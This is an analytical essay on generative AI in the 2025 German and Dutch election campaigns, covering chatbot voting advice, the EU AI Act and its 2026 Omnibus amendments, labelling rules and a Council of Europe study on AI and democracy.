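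De León and colleagues advise against both. They argue that chatbots draw on unverifiable material from the internet, can misstate what parties stand for or repeat biases in their training data, and present the result as objective. Many people look for voting advice only in the last days of a campaign, when they have little time to check it. De León and colleagues also report that 69 per cent of respondents worried about other people getting incorrect political information from AI, and take this as a sign that most people understand the risks. This is weak evidence, since people commonly think others are easier to mislead than they are.

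The post's firmest evidence comes from the Dutch data protection authority, which tested four chatbots against StemWijzer and Kieskompas in October 2025. The chatbots' top recommendation was either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA more than 56 per cent of the time. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80 per cent. The post names ten parties, so if the test had represented them equally, those two should have come first in about a fifth of cases. Some parties almost never appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

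The authority used constructed voter profiles, as Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote* notes, so it knew which party each chatbot should have recommended. Real users may ask vaguer questions, argue with the answer or ask only for facts. The test also covers four products at one moment, and companies update them often. It shows that the advice was lopsided but not why, so the post's explanation about training data remains a plausible guess.

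The test also did not measure whether anyone followed the advice. The liberal party D66 barely appeared in the recommendations but came first in the election, narrowly ahead of the PVV. This result would be unsurprising if few people asked chatbots for advice, or if those who did ignored it. The bias would matter more if many voters relied on chatbots, because it favoured two parties far apart politically over the parties between them.

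Chatbots can also repeat false claims about the election itself. After Wilders alleged fraud in the Dutch vote, HEIO's researchers saw ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude include fraud stories in their answers about the election's integrity. Both soon began quoting the official rebuttals too.

### Is the influence overestimated?

*Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, rests much of its argument on older research about how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans chose in general elections. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. If professional campaigns with huge budgets achieve so little, cheaper images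 and messages are unlikely to achieve much more. AI content also has to compete for attention with everything else people see, and voters already have party loyalties and identities that often go back years.

This argument is strong for the kind of content that Kruschinski and Votta counted. It is weaker for the Netherlands, where voters choose among many parties and switching to a similar one takes less persuasion than switching from Republican to Democrat. It also applies less to chatbots that argue with voters.

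Simon and Altay add that the focus on AI distracts from larger threats, such as laws or practices that stop people from voting, intimidation of election officials, and attacks on journalists and politicians. Some of HEIO's other findings support them. About 23,000 fake accounts from Vietnam liked posts on Timmermans's Facebook page, and Wilders's baseless fraud claims contributed to a surge of similar posts on X. Neither depended on synthetic images. But the fake arrest was an attack on a politician, so studying AI can also mean studying one of those larger threats.

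Helberger and colleagues write that AI did not swing the elections of 2024, citing Simon and Altay. They also agree with Simon and Altay that AI's effects depend less on the technology than on the society, organisations and rules around it. They differ in judging that the balance currently "tilts toward risks for democratic discourse integrity". This judgement concerns the quality of public debate, which can decline without changing who wins, while Simon and Altay mainly ask whether AI changes election results.

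The best support for this claim is that far-right parties were among the heaviest users of AI in both countries and most AI content carried no label. Helberger and colleagues also fear that synthetic content will displace serious debate as parties chase engagement. That had not happened in 2025, when AI content made up only 1.3 or 1.4 per cent of posts, and the Dutch figures showed no clear gain in engagement from using it outside Facebook. The benefits of AI are also harder to count than the harms, because a database can record a hateful image but not a speech that AI translated for a small party's volunteers.

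Kruschinski and Votta are less alarmed in their own article, published three weeks after the Council of Europe study they helped to write. They conclude that fears of AI-driven disruption "may be overstated" compared with concerns about who uses synthetic content and how openly. The joint study is partly a forecast. It describes a time when established parties are still cautious and governments can act before current practices become entrenched. Its judgement will look sounder if those parties start to copy the AfD and the PVV, and otherwise too gloomy.

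## What he and his co-authors recommend to platforms and regulators

De Vreese and his co-authors do not trust technology companies to police themselves in elections, and most of their advice is about what the law should require. In 2024 they asked who must check the AI tools that campaigns use, and by 2026 they were also asking who owns the computers those tools run on.

### Promises from the companies

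At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies signed a "tech accord" on deceptive AI in that year's elections. By Helberger and de Vreese's summary, the companies promised to limit the creation of deceptive election content and to add signals to help people recognise authentic material. They would also try to detect AI-made content, respond to it quickly and proportionately, and use the year to learn and to raise public awareness. "This all sounds wonderful", the two wrote in June 2024, but it remained to be seen how the companies would carry out these promises and whether the measures would work.

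They also thought the accord was too narrow because it dealt only with deception. A campaign can use generative AI to discourage people from voting, or to mass-produce personalised messages, without faking anything.

The later German campaign supports their scepticism, since mainstream parties left most of their AI visuals unlabelled despite an agreement among several of them. Helberger and colleagues concluded in the Council of Europe study that voluntary self-regulation "proves insufficient". Their evidence concerns labels, though, and does not show whether the accord's other promises, such as detecting deceptive content, were kept.

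Outsiders need data to check such promises. In 2023 de Vreese had already asked for funding to accompany the access to platform data that the Digital Services Act promised researchers. A university team can make little use of that access if it has nobody to process the data.

The gaps in the election studies show why he cared about this. Researchers who collect public posts can see what a party published and how many people reacted, but not which users the platform showed it to. Surveys record what people think they saw. Platform records could link the posts to the survey answers, and show whether a recommender system favours synthetic content or whether the accounts that post it were already popular. They would not show what a chatbot told a voter privately, unless the chatbot's provider also had to open its records.

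### A small party and a general chatbot

Helberger and de Vreese expected the AI Act to turn most of the accord's promises into legal duties. Late in the negotiations, legislators had also added AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election", or people's voting behaviour, to the list of high-risk systems. A high-risk system may go on the market, but its provider must manage its risks continuously and meet standards for the data used to train and test it. Helberger and de Vreese thought these requirements could do real good, for example by preventing providers from training a campaign system on forums where men are heavily overrepresented, or on data that includes Russian and Chinese bot content.

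The difficulty lies in the word "intended". A general chatbot has no particular purpose, so its maker does not normally intend it to influence votes, but the party that uses it for campaigning does. Under the Act, whoever gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties for that use.

Suppose a small party with a dozen volunteers has a list of its supporters' ages, districts and main concerns. It asks ChatGPT to write each supporter a different letter, urging a young tenant to vote for its rent policy and a farmer for its position on nitrogen. The letters are meant to influence votes, so the use appears to be high-risk, and the party becomes the provider. It must now assess the risks, document the system and show that the training data were suitable, even though it has never seen the data and cannot inspect them.

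A party that used OpenAI's model for campaigning could ask the company for help. The EU's AI Act generally obliges the original provider to assist, but not if the provider has prohibited high-risk use. Helberger and de Vreese pointed out that OpenAI's terms excluded campaigning. The party would therefore breach its contract, carry most of the legal burden and have no right to the information it needed. They called this unfair and feared it would widen the gap between rich and poor parties. "Simply signing off from responsibility via the Terms of Use cannot be the solution", they wrote.

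The article cites a draft of the Act, but its argument largely holds under the final text. The election entry it cites as 8(aa) is point 8(b) of Annex III in the version on EUR-Lex. The article does not mention that this entry exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign's administration or logistics. The party could use the chatbot to plan canvassing routes or draw up a rota without taking on these duties. The exemption does not cover the letters, because voters read them. It is less clear whether it covers a speech that the chatbot drafts and the candidate rewrites.

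The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. Letters tailored to each supporter's circumstances may well involve profiling. The party would have a better chance of an exemption if it instead sent a single leaflet to the whole district, which would not involve profiling.

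The article overstates what passes to the party by including the monitoring of systemic risks among the duties that move with the intended purpose. Under the final Act, that duty stays with the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and it covers foreseeable harm to democratic processes. OpenAI cannot transfer it to a party through its terms of use. The party takes on only the separate duties for the high-risk system.

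In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. This would help the small party. But the same paragraph keeps the opt-out for a provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so the gap that de Vreese and his co-authors criticised two years earlier remains.

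Another amended paragraph requires a company that supplies an AI model for someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access it will provide. This requirement has no equivalent opt-out and could help a political party that builds its own campaign tool on a commercial model. A supplier that does not want political customers can presumably still refuse the contract.

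The opt-out is partly defensible. A company that bars campaigns from using its product may be trying to prevent harm, and it would be odd to make it assist customers who break its rules. The opt-out is harder to defend if the company knows that parties use the product anyway and does little to stop them. A rule that let providers rely on the exclusion only if they made a serious effort to enforce it would answer much of Helberger and de Vreese's complaint.

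The gap between rich and poor parties may also be narrower than de Vreese and his co-authors feared, because neither can inspect OpenAI's training data. A rich party's advantage is that it can pay lawyers, or buy from a supplier that accepts political customers and the paperwork that comes with them.

The test of intended purpose also means that a small party's letters are more likely to count as a high-risk use than lopsided voting advice from a general chatbot, even though the advice may matter more. The chatbots that Dutch regulators found steering voters towards two parties were general products that nobody had sold as a means of influencing votes.

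### What the law requires in December 2026

For now, the small party faces none of the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for election systems and the other uses on the same list. The main rules that bear on campaigns stand as follows:

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and deception by AI | Providers and users | 2 February 2025 |
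| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk for the most capable | Model makers | 2 August 2025 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Visible disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text | Those who publish it, including parties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for systems intended to influence votes | Providers, including parties that take on that role | 2 December 2027 |

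The date for the ban comes from the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and the later dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The law firm Garrigues also describes the extra four months for older generative systems. That period ended this week.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards for how providers should comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. According to the European Parliament, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. Companies could hardly have followed unpublished standards, but the delay means that voters in any election before December 2027 will not have the safeguards that Helberger and de Vreese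 welcomed.

The Omnibus also makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems built into very large platforms and systems such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the product. National authorities still supervise parties that only use these systems. If the small party's letters caused trouble, a national authority would deal with the party and the AI Office would deal with OpenAI, so neither would be responsible for the whole case.

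### Can labels work?

Labelling is their only recommendation that is now law, and it has public support. In a German survey of 1,991 people cited by Helberger and colleagues, most respondents wanted mandatory labels on AI-made campaign content, especially on realistic depictions of people or events. Fewer wanted bans. People who knew more about AI tended to favour disclosure and oppose bans.

The German and Dutch campaigns all took place before the disclosure duty began to apply, so their low labelling rates are evidence about voluntary labels and do not show that compulsory labels fail. Partial labelling may also mislead viewers. If a third of AI images carry a label, viewers who get used to seeing it may take the other two thirds for photographs.

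Mandatory labelling will not cover everything either. The Act requires a visible label on deepfakes, which it defines more broadly than usual to include objects, places and events as well as people. But the content must resemble something that exists and falsely appear authentic. Most of the AI visuals in the German campaign showed ordinary citizens, many of whom presumably never existed. A party could argue that an invented family in an invented street does not resemble any real people or place. The AI provider must still mark such content with a hidden signal, but voters see the marking only if the platform reads the signal and displays it.

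Disclosure rules are lighter for AI-written text. A party must disclose that a text is AI-written when the text informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most campaign teams could meet that condition by having a press officer read the text before posting it.

A label that people notice can correct a false belief about where a picture came from, but deepfakes can damage politicians even when viewers recognise them as fake. Labels are still worth having because they cost little and help researchers and journalists identify what to count. They are suited to deceptive content, but do little about content that people enjoy because it is hateful.

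The details now depend partly on codes of practice, which companies help draw up. Unlike the tech accord, the AI Act text published by the Future of Life Institute lets the Commission impose common rules if it finds a code on marking and labelling inadequate.

### The case for enforcing the rules

Eight months before the EU passed the Omnibus, when technology companies were pressing it to pause the AI Act, de Vreese argued against loosening the rules. In *Europe wrote the AI rulebook. Can it deliver on its ambitions?* (Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese, 2025), he, Helberger and José van Dijck, a Dutch scholar of digital media, supported simpler bureaucracy but gave "a clear 'no'" to weaker protection for citizens and for the organisations that use AI.

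They argue that good regulation creates demand for AI. A doctor or farmer who trusts the rules spends less time working out which products are safe, investors face fewer legal risks, and consumers worry less. This is plausible, but the article offers no figures, and the benefit depends on rules that companies know how to follow. In October 2025 most of the standards for high-risk systems did not exist, so a hospital would have learned little about a product from its supplier's legal duties.

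The political argument is stronger. The three say that companies Europeans depend on every day are using that position to challenge laws passed by elected bodies. They say this threatens Europe's "democratic sovereignty", its ability to set its own rules for technology. In their view, replacing a giant American cloud company with a giant European one would bring Europe no closer to that goal. They want open protocols, systems that work together, a right for citizens to contest decisions, and the option of not using AI. They also propose a "Continental AI Democracy Action plan" to strengthen the institutions that enforce the rules, alongside the EU's existing plans for promoting AI.

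The Omnibus keeps the duties for election systems in the law, but nobody benefits from them for another year, so it does not fit neatly on either side of their line between bureaucracy and protection. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the same delay from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act regulates too much and requires too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing it. She disagrees with the October article about what the rules should be, but postponement satisfies neither position. If the standards are ready by late 2027, the delay will have meant sixteen months without that protection. If they are not, there will be strong pressure to postpone again.

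### The Council of Europe study

*Generative AI and Democracy*, dated 10 June 2026, goes furthest beyond elections. Thirteen researchers led by Helberger and de Vreese prepared it for the Steering Committee on Democracy of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. They examined journalism, campaigns and the infrastructure both rely on, including chips, data centres and cloud services.

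Helberger and colleagues conclude that two problems probably challenge democracy more than striking deepfakes or illegal hate messages do. The first is the mass of poor, polarising and discriminatory content that anyone can now produce. Investigative reporting takes time and money that a good-looking AI video does not, so reliable information becomes harder to find and to fund. The second is that the companies that already control much of the distribution of information are gaining power over its production, while news organisations lose control of their technology, income and audiences.

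The evidence for these two problems differs in kind from the evidence on campaigns. For campaigns, the researchers counted posts and found that only a small share had AI visuals so far. For corporate power, they rely mainly on contracts, market structure and individual incidents. OpenAI had announced seven deals with publishers based in Europe. Newspapers such as *Le Parisien* use editing software that runs on Amazon's cloud, so even summarising an article can depend on Amazon. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, which changed what millions of people might see.

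These facts establish that a few companies hold a great deal of power, but they are weaker evidence of how the companies use it. The study suggests, for example, that it is "not unthinkable" that a government might one day have AI models play down words such as "diversity". It is reasonable to guard against this, but a possibility is not the same kind of evidence as 945 posts that someone has examined. Case evidence may be the best available for some of these claims, because nobody can run an experiment in which half of Europe has different cloud providers. Researchers could measure others by comparing how newspapers with and without an OpenAI contract report on OpenAI, or by recording what it costs a newsroom to change supplier.

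De Vreese and his co-authors place their hopes in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that binds the states that join it. They regard the AI Act as product law that must weigh democracy against innovation and the internal market, whereas the convention starts from human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires states to manage AI's risks to all three and has provisions on overcoming inequality, public consultation, digital literacy and the right to complain. But this breadth comes with wide discretion for governments, which may apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. That is a serious limitation, because the problems the co-authors identify largely concern private companies.

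The study makes three recommendations to the Council of Europe. The first is to give substantive guidance on when generative AI endangers human rights and democracy, and on which uses are unacceptable. The Council already has a guidance note on generative AI and freedom of expression, from December 2025, and a method called HUDERIA for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. It could extend this work to elections by stating, with examples, when a personalised political message becomes manipulation. The authors sensibly advise regulators to start from how campaigns really use personalisation, because earlier fears of highly effective microtargeted advertising "were not borne out by the evidence". Elsewhere, however, they cite research that describes AI-driven personalisation as a potential "manipulation machine", so they have not entirely settled how serious the risk is.

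The second recommendation is to encourage "public interest innovation", meaning AI that puts society's interests ahead of a few companies' profits. The most concrete tool is public procurement. A ministry or public broadcaster buying an AI system could require it to work with other suppliers' products, and publish its assessment of the risks. The authors have in mind projects such as GPT-NL, a Dutch language model whose developers pay publishers to license their news archives. The authors concede that even such a model depends on hardware and cloud services that a few companies dominate.

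They also admit that there is "currently little guidance" on what public interest innovation means, and ask the Council of Europe to supply it. The recommendation's central term is therefore not yet defined well enough to act on. For example, if a city wants to translate election information into ten languages, an American chatbot may do it best and reach the most residents, which serves inclusion, while an open European model may do it less well but reduce dependence. The study supports both aims but gives the city no way to rank them. Measures such as open standards and published risk assessments can be adopted without a definition.

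The third recommendation concerns democratic resilience and the ability to govern. A government that depends on a company's software may find that company hard to regulate. De Vreese and his co-authors cite the suspension of a Microsoft account belonging to Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after which the Dutch government concluded that such dependence could reduce public institutions' autonomy. They want the Council to help states map these dependencies, though a map is useful only if a government is then willing to pay for alternatives. They also recommend funding watchdogs, giving equality bodies access to documents about the data and design of AI systems, and having the Council monitor generative AI in elections. Election monitoring is the easiest of these measures to start, since two of the paper's authors have already done it in Germany and the Netherlands.

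The recommendations do not bind the Council or its member states. A draft resolution by the Italian politician Deborah Bergamini for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly expresses deep concern about AI's "potentially disruptive impact" on democracy. Bergamini (2026) submitted it on 2 June, eight days before the study's date, so it is not a response to the study.
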